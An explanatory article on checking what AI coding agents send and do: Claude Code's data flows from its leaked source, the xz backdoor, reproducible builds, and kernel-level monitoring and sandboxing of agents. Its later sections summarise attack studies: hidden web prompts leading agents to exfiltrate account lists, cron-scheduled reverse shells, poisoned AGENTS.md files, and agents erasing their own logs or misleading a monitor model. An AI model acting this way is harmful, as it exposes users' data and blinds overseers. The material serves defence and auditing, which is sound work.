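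Anthropic's retention period for this text is 30 days or five years for consumers, and in May 2026 the standard period for businesses was 30 days. Some businesses have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which Anthropic promises not to store the conversation. According to *API and data retention*, a newer Anthropic page for customers who connect their own software to its models, the company does not keep conversations by default, except with certain models that require 30 days. These include Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic says customers cannot use under zero data retention without express authorisation. So Anthropic has a copy for a time for most people who connect directly to it, and the leaked code can't be used to confirm when the company deletes that copy.

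There is no evidence of the third act, making a separate copy of the user's code as Grok Build did. Rakutko looked for such a copy and concluded, "Your prompts aren't being exfiltrated. Your code stays local." That is accurate about telemetry, where the client replaces the text of prompts with a placeholder and file contents with hashes, but it is too strong overall because his own article describes code going to the model. The network captures that compared Claude Code with Grok Build also showed no upload of the repository by Claude Code.

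He did find narrower channels that carry text. A feature called team memory sends Anthropic the full contents of notes that the agent keeps for a group of colleagues, up to 200 files of 250 KB each. The client skips files that appear to contain passwords or keys, but the notes it sends could well quote code. If users agree when Claude Code asks for a transcript, it uploads the conversation, including any source code, and Anthropic keeps it for up to six months. Anthropic keeps transcripts sent with the feedback command for five years. Earlier in 2025, it had promised to store those for only 30 days, so anyone who relies on a retention period has reason to recheck the page periodically.

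Antlers was therefore right that files leave the machine and that, for most direct users, Anthropic keeps them for a while. The evidence does not support Notebookcheck's claim that the whole working environment is mirrored. Anthropic's known replies address the packaging mistake and the swearing record, but not this accusation.

### What a network capture would have missed

Reading the source is better than capturing network traffic for finding the conditions under which a client sends data. The function that controls enhanced telemetry first checks whether the user has set a variable on their own machine to turn it on or off. If they have, the client follows that setting. Otherwise, it checks Anthropic's flag. Users could not have learned from a traffic capture that they can control this themselves by setting the variable.

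Source code can also show what programmers were trying to prevent. Rakutko describes a rule that stops programmers from adding text to a telemetry event unless they label it with a long name stating that they have verified it is not code or a file path. The rule makes an accidental leak less likely, but a programmer can still apply the label wrongly.

The leaked source also contained features that no user could run. One, called Kairos, is an assistant that stays on in the background and acts without waiting for a request. *Inside Claude Code* explains that the build tool sets the flags for several such features to "false" in the public program. The tool then removes the unused code, so neither a capture nor binary analysis could have revealed them. Code that is disabled for the public can also mislead someone reading the source. For example, one prompt invites frustrated users to share their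 transcripts. Anthropic shows it only to its own employees, but someone who read that part alone might report that customers see it.

The code shows what each server-side flag does and its default value, but not the value Anthropic's server currently sends to a particular user. For example, Datadog is off by default, but a given user's client may still be using it. The code also doesn't show which files the model will request.

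A leak also shows only one version of the program. In June 2026 a developer examined the program file of version 2.1.196 and found a function that altered the date in the standing instructions to the model. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) described it as a hidden marker. According to the security vendor Penligent, it could replace the apostrophe in "Today's" with a near-identical character and the hyphens in the date with slashes. The newsletter Supercharged reports that it took effect when a user's requests went through an address other than Anthropic's own, and that the client then compared the computer's time zone and that address with two hidden lists. An Anthropic engineer called it an experiment, begun in March, to catch unauthorised resellers and to stop others from training rival models on Claude's output. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users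 after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed it after the discovery.

Anthropic had not disclosed the marker. Supercharged traces it back at least to version 2.1.91 of 2 April, three version numbers after the leak. Either the leaked code did not contain it yet or its many readers overlooked it. The engineer's date of March is consistent with both. A network capture would have recorded the marker every time it was sent, but few readers would notice an unusual apostrophe.

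### Who can read this much code

Willison counted 844,530 lines in Grok Build and 950,933 in the client of Codex, which OpenAI publishes as open source. Both counts leave out blank lines and comments, which the 512,000 for Claude Code probably does not. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 lines an hour for six hours a day, or 1,800 lines a day:

- Claude Code: 512,000 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 284 working days
- Grok Build: 844,530 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 469 working days
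- Codex: 950,933 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 528 working days

The pace is an assumption, and parts of the code would slow anyone down. AkitaOnRails describes a 3,167-line function in Claude Code with conditions nested twelve levels deep, and considers the largest files too big for anyone to review with confidence.

The program would have changed many times before the reviewer finished. Claude Code went from version 2.1.88 on 30 March to 2.1.196 by 30 June, which is 108 version numbers in 92 days. Anthropic may have skipped some numbers, and most updates change only a small part of the code. A reviewer of an openly published client such as Codex can compare two versions and read only the differences. Readers of the leak couldn't do this because they had only one version and no authorised source for the next.

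Few people need to read all half a million lines, though. Rakutko, working alone, answered a narrower question by finding the places where the program records and sends events. One such place is enough to show that a client sends some item of data. Showing that it never does takes much more work, because the reader has to find every place where the program can open a connection and trace the data back from each. Even that is less work than reading all the code.

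AI models now do some of this reading. Willison had Claude Code help him explore the source of Grok Build, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked the Secret Roadmap of Claude Code* used Claude to read Claude Code's source. In July the software company bem (2026) had the AI model Kimi K3 take apart a command-line agent's program file, examine its telemetry, flags and permissions, and write the article about it. With this help, a small team can realistically check each new version. But a model can overlook or misread things, and someone who distrusts Anthropic should not rely on Anthropic's model to examine Anthropic's program. A model's findings are most useful when they point to exact lines that a person can read.

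### An open client with a remote model

The leak did not include Claude's weights or training data. Codex's client is also separate from OpenAI's models, since it runs on the user's machine and the models usually run on OpenAI's servers. Outsiders can still use a client's published source to see how it assembles each request, whether it removes passwords before sending, and whether it has another way to send files. They can also modify the client, as someone did without Anthropic's permission when they used the leaked source to make a version of Claude Code without telemetry. Codex's licence allows such changes, and xAI adapted some of Codex's tools for Grok Build. People who install a prebuilt program also need evidence that it was built from the published source.

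An open client is no more useful than a closed one for checking what the provider does with a request after receiving it. For example, OpenAI's setting that controls whether it trains on users' code takes effect on its servers, so a user could read all 950,933 lines of Codex without learning whether OpenAI respects that setting.

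## The xz backdoor: whether the program that runs matches its source

A reviewer who has read all of an open client's source code still has to establish that the installed program was built from it. In early 2024 an attacker exploited this gap between source and program to get a backdoor into pre-release versions of several Linux distributions (operating systems made up of the Linux kernel and thousands of other programs). The backdoor was in xz Utils, a small set of compression tools that includes liblzma, a library many other programs load. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) reports that version 5.6.0, from late February, and version 5.6.1, from 9 March, both contained the malicious code. The case didn't involve AI, but an agent's client on Linux relies on libraries like liblzma, and the installed client could itself differ from its published source in the same way.

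### The repository and the release archive

Open-source projects usually keep their code and its history in a public repository. Many also publish each release as a compressed archive, called a tarball, and distributions often build from the archive. GitHub automatically makes an archive that exactly matches the repository. But C programmers commonly make another on their own machines, with slightly different contents, as *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) explains. They typically add generated configuration scripts, so that users don't have to install the tools that generate them. *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, a Debian developer's audit published by Optimized by Otto, found many such files in xz's archives, so it was normal for the archives to differ from the repository.

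The attacker split the backdoor between xz's public repository and its hand-made release archives. Most of it was in the repository, disguised as compressed test files, which nobody expects to be readable. The line that started unpacking those files and adding their contents to the library was in a configuration script that appeared only in the archives. Someone who read the repository would have found two odd test files and no code that used them. Checking the archive's signature wouldn't have helped either. The signature was genuine, because the releases came from a co-maintainer who had contributed to xz for about two years under the name Jia Tan.

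### Half a second

Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that remote logins to his Debian test machines were using too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. Freund (2024), *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that a failed login took 0.299 seconds with the old library and 0.807 with the new one. He compared recordings of what the processor executed with the backdoor active and inactive to find where they diverged. He found the backdoor's code in the archives that the xz project itself had published, after first suspecting Debian's package.

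Openness did little to help anyone notice the backdoor. The distributions' packagers imported the new versions without spotting it, and Freund reacted to a slow program, which an attentive user of a closed system might also have noticed.

Openness helped much more with the analysis. Freund says he is neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, yet he could compare the archive with the repository, identify the change that had added the test files, and find later changes that tried to hide the errors the backdoor was causing. Florian Weimer isolated the injected code, and Vegard Nossum wrote a script to detect affected machines. GitHub soon disabled the repository, but other copies existed, and Patrakov (2024), in *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma*, reposted Freund's links using one of them. A researcher who finds something similar in a closed system can take the program apart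 but has no build scripts or history to compare it with, and usually depends on the maker to explain how the code got there.

### How a reproducible build works

*reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate an identical file, down to the last bit. Compiling the same code twice often produces different files, so developers have to work to make builds reproducible.

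Developers first make sure that each build uses the same inputs. When Debian's machines build a package, they save a file that lists the exact version of every tool and library used. Developers then remove whatever still varies between builds. Timestamps are by far the most common cause of differences, followed by the name of the folder where the build took place. The usual solution for timestamps is a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which gives every tool a fixed date to use instead of the current time.

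Next, someone independent of the original builder recreates the recorded environment on another machine and builds the program again. The two then compare hashes of their files. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing one bit of a file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash.

Suppose that a distribution publishes a small program, and that two volunteers, Ana and Ben, rebuild it from the same source with the same tools:

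| Builder | Date of build | Hash begins |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | 3 March | 2af8 |
| Ana | 3 March | 2af8 |
| Ben | 4 March | 5e07 |

Ben can see from the hash that his file differs, but not where. He runs diffoscope, a tool that unpacks two files and lists their differences, and it finds only one. The published program contains the text "built 3 March" and his contains "built 4 March". Ana's copy matched because she happened to build on the same day as the developer. The developer changes the program to record the release date instead of the build date, and after that all three get the same hash.

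Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that works with many distributions, describes a similar case. An automatic rebuilder for the Arch Linux distribution had built a copy of grep, a text-search tool, that matched the published one, but a user could not. The build downloads translations from a remote site, so its result depends on when someone runs it.

If Ben had found a function in the other two copies that was missing from his own, he couldn't have assumed that the majority was right, because Ana and the distribution might both have used the same infected tool. Somebody has to find the cause of each mismatch, and most turn out to be harmless.

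A match proves that the published program is what those tools make from that source. The source may still be malicious, and reviewers may have read a different copy of it. The tools may also have inserted code.

### Would rebuilding have exposed xz?

Rebuilding the package by Debian's procedure would almost certainly not have exposed the backdoor. The malicious line was in the archive that Debian used as its source, and *On the critical path to implant backdoors* points out that a reproducible build from a compromised archive does not help. According to Freund, the injected script acted only under certain conditions, for instance when someone was building a Debian or RPM package (the formats that most large distributions use) for an ordinary 64-bit PC. A rebuilder who recreated Debian's environment would have met those conditions, produced the same backdoored library and reported a match.

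Building from the repository would have left out the malicious line, and comparing the result with the published library would have revealed the extra code. It is therefore useful to compare the release archive with the repository before anyone compiles the code. *Debian Taco*, a developer's blog post, describes a service that does this kind of check every week by recreating the release archives of several projects from their source code. Recreating the xz archive in the same way would have produced one without the malicious line.

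Debian has a newer service called debaudit, which Giraud describes as checking the integrity of source packages. *Re: Include git commit id and git tree id* (2026), a January message on Debian's developer list, reported that about 8% of original archives could not be proven identical to the ones their developers had published. xz would have passed this check, because the compromised archives were the ones its developers had published. A second check compares Debian's source packages with the repositories where Debian's packagers work, and could verify about 75% of them. xz would probably have passed that too, because Debian had imported the whole archive, including the malicious line, into its own repository.

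Researchers have also proposed defences that don't depend on finding the right source. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes a sandbox that isolates the phases of a build, and explains how this would have kept the backdoor out of the library. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), AI models compared the compiled library from version 5.6.0 with one from an earlier, clean version. GPT-5 flagged the changes as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini classified them as benign when using its own summaries, but as malicious when using GPT-5's. The test is weak evidence that the models would detect a new backdoor, because the xz backdoor was already famous and their training data may have included descriptions of it.

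### Thompson's compiler

Even a reader who has the right source and a matching build still has to trust the compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his Turing Award lecture how a compiler can insert code that isn't in any source file. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had published the idea ten years earlier.

A compiler is a program, and developers normally compile each new version with an older one. Suppose an attacker changes a compiler's source in two ways. When the compiler compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. When it compiles its own source, it adds both changes to the new compiler. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the original, clean source. Anyone who compiles the clean source with the infected compiler gets another infected compiler, and reading the source won't reveal the cause.

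According to *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), Thompson used this attack to subvert another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed. He also altered the disassembler, which might have revealed the extra instructions. Ordinary reproducible builds don't solve this problem, because two rebuilders who use the same infected compiler will get the same infected program and matching hashes.

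The main reply is diverse double-compiling, which David A. Wheeler developed in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010). It uses a second compiler of different origin. Let *s* be the published source of the suspect compiler, *A* the suspect program itself and *T* the second compiler, and write *T*(*s*) for what *T* produces from *s*. If *A* was made by compiling its own source, an honest *A* satisfies *A* = *A*(*s*). The test has two stages:

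1. Compile the source with the second compiler: *B* = *T*(*s*). The file *B* will differ from *A*, because *T* chooses different machine instructions, but it should behave as *s* specifies.
2. Compile the source again with the result: *C* = *B*(*s*).

If *A* matches *s*, *A* and *B* are two versions of the same compiler and must produce the same output from the same input, so *C* should be identical to *A*. If *A* contains code that isn't in *s*, *C* will lack that code and the hashes will differ.

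The test assumes that *T* does not contain the same hidden code, or any other code that would affect this particular compilation, though it can have other faults. *T* must also be able to compile the source correctly, the suspect compiler must always give the same output for the same input, the tester must know which options its makers used, and the computer running the test must be trustworthy. If all this holds, a match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, though malicious code written openly in the source would pass. Wheeler gave a formal proof and demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that he had deliberately corrupted.

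Finding an independent *T* is the hard part in practice. In February 2026, Reproducible Builds reported on a master's thesis by Laurent Huberdeau that presents a C compiler that can build itself starting from human-readable source and any standard Unix shell. Many unrelated shells exist, so an attacker would have to corrupt every one a tester might choose.

### Debian, NixOS and other distributions in 2026

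Debian has moved quickly. When it began trying to rebuild the packages it actually distributes, in late 2024, fewer than 30% matched, as Levsen (2024), in *Reproducible Builds*, reported. By May 2026 the results for ordinary 64-bit PCs were much better:

| Part of Debian | Reproduced | Source packages that failed |
|---|---|---|
| forky (next release) | 97.2% | 512 |
| trixie (current stable release) | 95.6% | 803 |
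| trixie security updates | 82.7% | 15 |

These figures from Levsen leave out packages that are the same for every type of processor. Of those packages, 98.3% matched in forky and 91.7% in trixie. The lower figure for security updates comes from a small number of packages, but an auditor should still look at them because they replace programs on machines already in use.

Debian also no longer lets new packages into "testing", the collection that becomes the next stable release, if nobody can reproduce them. Gevers (2026) announced the rule in May in *bits from the release team*. It also blocks new versions of packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. The release team grants exceptions, and for now it isn't removing older packages that have never been reproducible. The rule applies to the release that Levsen expects in 2027.

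Debian still runs an older stress test that builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions. For forky on the same type of processor, the two copies match for 95.4% of packages, according to Reproducible Builds. This test is good at finding fragile packages, but both copies come from the test system, so it could not reveal a break-in on Debian's own build machines, whereas rebuilding the published packages could. Gevers likewise argues that users need to know whether the programs they actually run can be reproduced.

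NixOS, a distribution designed around precisely described builds, has no such rule. *NixOS designed to be reproducible* (RaitoBezarius, 2024), a comment by one of its developers, says that the project encourages identical results but doesn't require them. Studies have nevertheless found more than 90% of over 80,000 Nix packages reproducible. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) presents a system that gathers rebuild results from many people, because monitoring at that scale was still an unsolved problem. NixOS's public tracking page gives a reproducibility rate of 96.59% for its minimal installation image and everything needed to build it, but that figure dates from February 2025.

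In December 2025, Engelen reported in *Reproducing the NixOS Minimal ISO* (2025) that he had reproduced the image for the latest release. He built nearly everything from source, but he started from a 2020 copy of NixOS and relied on the compilers in it. A few packages, including the one for the Go programming language, started from finished programs that their developers supplied.

Levsen counts about five independent rebuilders for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. Reproducible Builds reports that openSUSE's build service gained support for checking reproducibility in spring 2026.

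We can infer little about AI agents from these figures, because people often install an agent's client from a programmers' registry, as they can with Claude Code, rather than from their distribution. Packages in those registries are far less likely to be reproducible. In a study of 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main registry for Python software, two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical packages for only 15.4% and 19.1% of the releases they rebuilt, according to Reproducible Builds. Many of the differences don't affect how the program runs. Using a tool that ignores such differences, the researchers could establish that 60.2% and 78.9% of the packages rebuilt from equivalent source were also equivalent. This evidence is useful but depends on the tool's rules about which differences are harmless.

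### Closed code beneath an open system

Even a machine that runs only Debian's open packages contains closed code. Wi-Fi adapters, graphics cards and disks have firmware, which is software that runs on the device itself, and most manufacturers don't publish its source. Most motherboard firmware, which starts before Linux, is also closed. Intel and AMD publish no source for their processors' microcode, a layer of internal instructions that they update with signed files. Most Linux drivers are open, but some are not. Nvidia has published the source of its kernel drivers for newer cards, but not the source of the cards' firmware or of much of the software that programs use to reach the cards.

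Debian keeps closed firmware in a separate section, which Levsen's rebuilding service also covers. A match there means much less than elsewhere, because the "source" of a firmware package is the manufacturer's finished file, and building the package mostly means copying that file into it. Two people can therefore build identical packages without either learning what the firmware does.

A coding agent that uploads too much uses ordinary programs to do it, so the open layers of the system can expose it. Closed firmware matters more to someone who suspects the manufacturer or a very capable attacker, because motherboard firmware and microcode run below the kernel and could in principle falsify what the kernel records. Replacing the motherboard firmware with coreboot, which is open, reduces this risk, but coreboot supports only some machines and often still needs closed components from the chip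 maker. On Apple's devices, much of the software above the firmware is closed too, so outsiders can't rebuild it.

### From reviewed source to the installed program

To connect a source review to a particular machine, an auditor first has to identify exactly which source went into the release, including its build scripts. This can be hard. In another study, which Reproducible Builds summarised in July, the usual method of following version labels in the repository worked for 85% of 2,984 PyPI packages. For the rest, there were more than 10.3 million changes to search, which the researchers cut to under 65,000 by matching the files' contents.

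The auditor then needs a matching build, preferably from several independent people. Levsen, who runs Debian's service, asks others to set up their own and tells his audience not to put all their trust in him. Kettle, a system that Reproducible Builds described in May 2026, instead runs the build inside a protected virtual machine, and the processor signs a statement of which source went in and which program came out. An auditor who accepts that statement doesn't need to repeat the build but has to trust the processor's manufacturer.

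The last step is to show that the installed program is the one that matched. Debian users can run debian-repro-status, which in Levsen's example reported that 60 of 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible. The command looks up published results for the installed packages but doesn't examine the files on the disk. An auditor has to hash those files and compare the hashes with those of the files in the reproduced package, ideally after starting the machine from a separate clean drive, because a compromised system can return false file contents. Many computers also have a security chip that can record and sign hashes of the software loaded at start-up, which is a form of attestation.

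A distribution, or someone who had stolen its signing key, could also send one person a special version that no rebuilder sees. A transparency log would make this harder by requiring every published version to appear in a public list. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) proposed that independent monitors rebuild each changed package and raise an alarm if the hashes differ. Levsen still listed transparency logs as future work for Debian's rebuilders in May 2026.

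An outside auditor couldn't attempt the rebuild for the version of Grok Build that cereblab tested, because xAI has published no source labelled with that version.

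## Linux: recording an agent's actions from the kernel

The administrator of a Linux machine can record what an agent does without reading its source, rebuilding it or getting help from its maker. Every program has to make system calls to start another program, open a file or reach the network, and the Linux kernel can record those calls as they happen. This works for both open clients like Codex and closed ones like Claude Code. The administrator needs root, the account that can change anything on the machine. People usually have root access on their home computers but often lack it on company laptops.

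### The records one command leaves

Suppose the agent that summarises invoices runs this command:

`curl -T invoices/017.pdf -o receipt.txt https://files.example/`

curl is a common program for transferring data. The command uploads one invoice to a website and saves the site's reply as receipt.txt. Linux has a built-in recorder, the audit subsystem, which compares system calls with rules that the administrator has written and produces records of those that match. With suitable rules, the command leaves this trail:

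| Step | System call | What the audit records contain |
|---|---|---|
| The client starts a new process | clone | The numbers of the old and new processes |
| The new process becomes curl | execve | The program and its full arguments |
| curl opens the invoice | openat | The file's path, the user, and whether the call succeeded |
| curl contacts the website | connect | The server's numerical address and port |
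| curl opens receipt.txt | openat | The path, and a request to write |
| curl writes the reply | write | Normally nothing |

The name "files.example" appears only in the arguments. If the agent had run the command from a script, the arguments recorded when the script started would have included only the script's name, but the curl process would still have left its own record.

Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files* decodes a real event, in which a user ran "cat /etc/ssh/sshd_config" to try to display a file that only root may read. The attempt left four records with the same time stamp and serial number. The first identifies the system call and the program (/bin/cat), gives the process number (3538) and its parent's (2686), and shows that the call failed. The second gives the folder the command ran in, which is needed to locate the file if the path was relative. The third gives the file's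 path, owner and permissions. The fourth holds the whole command line, encoded in hexadecimal so that users can't type a command that confuses the software reading the log.

The record that identifies the call also carries a login ID. The system assigns this ID when someone logs in, and every later process inherits it, even after a switch to another account. If the agent runs under its user's own account, both have the same ID, and only the chain of parent processes shows which of them opened a file. Giving the agent a separate account avoids this confusion, but a background service that starts without a login may have no login ID. Grubb's manual page *audit.rules(7)* (2023) suggests a filter that selects ordinary users and excludes processes with no ID. An administrator who copied this filter could miss an agent running as a service.

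Other defaults can leave the log empty or incomplete. According to Ubuntu's manual for auditctl, the command that controls auditing, many systems come with a rule that makes every new process skip the administrator's rules. File rules don't record individual reads and writes, because these would overwhelm the log. They are matched against how the program asked to open the file. The audit log can therefore show that curl opened receipt.txt for writing, but not what it wrote. Programs can also submit file operations through a newer kernel interface called io_uring, which needs its own rules.

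An administrator who wants more detail can use eBPF, which runs small programs in the Linux kernel at chosen points to observe or restrict activity. Before loading a program, the kernel verifies that it will finish and will access only permitted memory. An eBPF program can track only one agent and its child processes, or count the bytes in each write. It can also attach to functions inside ordinary programs and libraries, which audit rules can't do.

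### Reading the model's traffic at the encryption library

None of these records shows why the agent uploaded invoice 017. The user may have asked for it, the model may have misunderstood, or the invoice may have contained a hidden instruction, and the system calls would be the same in all three cases. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the semantic gap and gives the example of an agent that is tidying some code when a web page tricks it into adding a backdoor. The agent's own log would show a script that ran successfully, and a system log would show a process writing to a file.

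AgentSight is meant to close the gap by recording the conversation with the model alongside the system calls. Many programs encrypt their traffic by passing readable text to a function called SSL_write in a library such as OpenSSL, and get decrypted replies from SSL_read. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to both functions and copies outgoing text before it is encrypted and replies after they are decrypted. It therefore needs no proxy or added certificate, unlike the network captures of Grok Build.

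A second set of eBPF programs records new processes, opened files and connections. AgentSight then uses three clues to link these events to the model's replies:

- whether the process descends from the agent
- whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply
- whether a file name, address or command in the reply also appears in the system call

For the invoice upload, the model's reply would contain the curl command, and moments later a child process of the agent would run curl with the same arguments. AgentSight puts the linked events in order and sends them to a second AI model, which judges whether the actions fit the task.

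Zheng and colleagues tried this in three cases. In the first, they asked a coding agent to download and build a program whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent the system's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the observing model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. In the second, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same incorrect arguments, and the observing model identified the cause. In the third, AgentSight tracked six coding agents working together and showed that some were waiting for files that others had locked.

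These cases show that the method can work, but they include only one attack, and the paper doesn't report a false alarm rate. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written, so a hidden prompt could in principle mislead it too. If the second model runs on a remote server, the user sends another company a record of private files and conversations to check what the first company received.

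Reading traffic at OpenSSL misses programs that use their own encryption code, unless the tester finds the equivalent functions in each one. Like a proxy, AgentSight can't read a file that the client encrypted before sending, but it would still record that the client opened the file and made a connection.

### Labels that stay with a file

AgentSight follows the agent's own processes and looks for effects soon after a reply, so it can miss a delayed attack. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack. An agent writes a malicious script and schedules it with cron, the Linux program that runs jobs at set times. An hour later, cron runs the script, which connects to the attacker's machine and gives the attacker a command line. The agent may have exited long before then. The process that makes the connection descends from cron, and the connection can't be matched to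 a recent reply from the model.

AgentLoupe also reads traffic at the encryption library, but it gives each new prompt a number, which it tracks inside the kernel. Any process the agent starts inherits the number. When the process writes a file, AgentLoupe assigns the number to the file, and any process that later opens or runs the file receives it. Network connections can carry the number too. In the cron attack, the agent's number passes to the script and the timetable, then an hour later to the process cron starts and that process's network connection. An investigator can search for the number to find the conversation that led to the attack.

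Bao and colleagues tested this attack with Claude Code, and AgentLoupe recovered the whole chain from 165 log entries. In another test, one session wrote a harmful instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that coding agents read when they start work. A later session read the file and ran the command when a user made an ordinary request. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. An AI model that reviewed the records rated both attacks threat level 5.

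The paper says AgentSight could not have traced either attack. This follows from AgentSight's design, but Bao and colleagues list a direct comparison on such attacks as future work. They did compare the cost of the two tools. The table shows how much longer each task took with monitoring:

| Task | AgentSight, tested by its makers | AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
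| Understanding a codebase | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The smaller differences are probably noise, since the first column is based on three runs per task and the other two on five. For example, AgentLoupe appeared to make compilation 0.1% faster with its labels switched off. Most people with reason to distrust an agent would still accept an 8% slowdown.

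The harder problem is that labels spread. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe a simpler tool that shows how this happens. Each process or file *x* has a mark *m*(*x*), which is 1 if the agent may have influenced it and 0 otherwise. Writing "∨" for "or", so that the result is 1 if either value is 1, the rules for a process *p* and a file *f* come to:

- when *p* writes to *f*: *m*(*f*) becomes *m*(*f*) ∨ *m*(*p*)
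- when *p* reads *f*: *m*(*p*) becomes *m*(*p*) ∨ *m*(*f*)

A new process takes its parent's mark, and a process that ends passes its mark back to its parent. Suppose the agent writes notes.txt, which gets the mark 1. When a backup program with the mark 0 reads notes.txt, the program's mark becomes 1. Every file it writes from then on also gets the mark 1, including copies of photographs the agent never touched. An investigator could find thousands of marked files and not know which ones matter.

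AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new number for each independent prompt and keeping only a link to the old one. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often it labels too much or misses a connection. AgentLoupe recognises prompts by looking for phrases typical of OpenAI's and Anthropic's message formats, so it might miss a model that uses another format. It keeps the labels in memory, so unless another program saves them, restarting the computer after a script is written but before it runs would lose the connection between the two events.

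Agent-Warden doesn't read the conversation, and it stores far less private text. In tests by Cui and colleagues, it slowed work by 0.2% to 3.5%. It can show that a file came from the agent, but the investigator has to work out which request led to it.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Even a perfect recording of the curl command wouldn't have stopped the upload. Linux also has several ways to make the kernel refuse a system call, and some need no special software.

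A separate user account is the simplest way to limit what an agent can reach. If the user's home folder is closed to other accounts, an agent with its own account can't open anything there until the user shares a folder with it. A container goes further and gives the agent its own view of files, processes and network, so files such as last year's invoices can be hidden from it entirely. The container still uses the machine's kernel, so a fault in the kernel could let the agent out.

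Landlock, part of Linux since 2021, lets a program without root give up access to everything outside chosen folders. The program can't undo this restriction, which also covers any process it starts. Newer versions can limit network connections by port number but not by destination, so Landlock can't allow the model's server while blocking every other website. Another Linux feature, seccomp, filters system calls by type and numerical arguments. It can stop a program from opening any network connection, but it can't block one particular file, because the kernel receives the file's path as a pointer to text elsewhere in memory, which seccomp can't read.

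Agents that work with the screen need different limits. On many Linux desktops, a portal (a system service that runs outside the program) shows the user a dialog for choosing a file or sharing a window, and gives the program only what the user picked. Portals control file access only for programs in a sandbox, because an ordinary program can open files directly. Older desktops built on the X11 display system also let any program capture other windows without the user's permission.

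These limits can rule out actions that a log leaves in doubt. If the agent's container never held last year's folder, the user knows that the agent didn't read it there, even without a log. But the agent needs the forty invoices and a connection to its model, and no sandbox can distinguish proper from improper use of that access. Recording is therefore most useful for the access that the user has to grant.

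Containers can also make recording harder. Lim, Stelea and colleagues note in *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* that a machine's built-in audit system often captures what happens inside containers poorly. When an agent starts a container through Docker, a background service, the new process isn't a child of the agent, so a monitor that follows only the agent's children misses it. Pirch and colleagues therefore had to watch Docker's commands as well when they monitored agents with eBPF.

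### Permission checks in the client

Many agents have their own permission checks, which ask the user before running a command or refuse to open certain files. These checks are part of the client, which normally has all the rights of the user who started it. A shell command can therefore open a file that the file tool refused to open, as Li and colleagues found, because the kernel only checks the user's permissions. A program the agent installs may also replace a tool the client relies on. The kernel's check applies to every program that tries to open the file, and the agent can't edit the kernel without root.

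Pirch and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They chose four open-source agents of the OpenClaw kind and tried sixteen attacks on each. Some attackers sent the agent messages, while others supplied a skill, an add-on that contains instructions and sometimes programs. Each agent ran in a virtual machine that the researchers reset before every attack. They used an eBPF monitor to determine what had happened, and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three attempts. Counting up their results gives this table:

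| Agent | Design | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, no sandbox by default | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted container | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Security first, sandboxed tools | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Small codebase, sandbox switched on | 7 | 8 | 1 |

The comparison between OpenClaw and NemoClaw is the most instructive, because NemoClaw runs OpenClaw and adds limits from outside. Those limits stopped attackers from rewriting the agent's code, changing its configuration, stealing passwords from the home folder, reading secrets from its environment and fetching arbitrary web pages. Most of the eleven attacks that still worked involved things inside the container. For instance, one user could ask the agent for another user's secrets, because a container can't separate users whose messages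 are both inside it.

Nanobot's sandbox stopped all five attacks meant to test sandboxing, but it works only on Linux and is off by default, so many users won't have this protection. Of the attacks that applied to each agent, seven of twelve worked on IronClaw and seven of fifteen on Nanobot. Four other attacks didn't apply to IronClaw because it lacked the features they needed. These counts don't account for some attacks being more serious than others.

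Two of the attacks, reading another user's data and sending messages to strangers, worked on every agent. Some of OpenClaw's checks were crude. Its security audit searched for eval, a risky programming command, but found it only when the brackets were on the same line as the command.

The choice of model also affected the results, perhaps more than the paper's conclusion suggests. The main tests used an open-weight Qwen model. When the researchers repeated the sixteen OpenClaw attacks with GPT-5.5, only five worked, including two on the agent's logs. However, they didn't adapt the prompts, as a determined attacker would have, and a model that refuses a request may comply when it is worded differently. The researchers tested versions from spring 2026 and reported the faults to the developers, so some may have been fixed.

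### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

In the main tests, an attacker could get three of the four agents, all except Nanobot, to erase entries from their own log files. A kernel log is safer because an agent without root can't edit the audit log or unload an eBPF program. But people do give agents root, for example to install software, and an attacker may get it through a flaw in the system. Zheng and colleagues describe the points AgentSight monitors as "tamper-proof", but that is true only while the agent doesn't have root.

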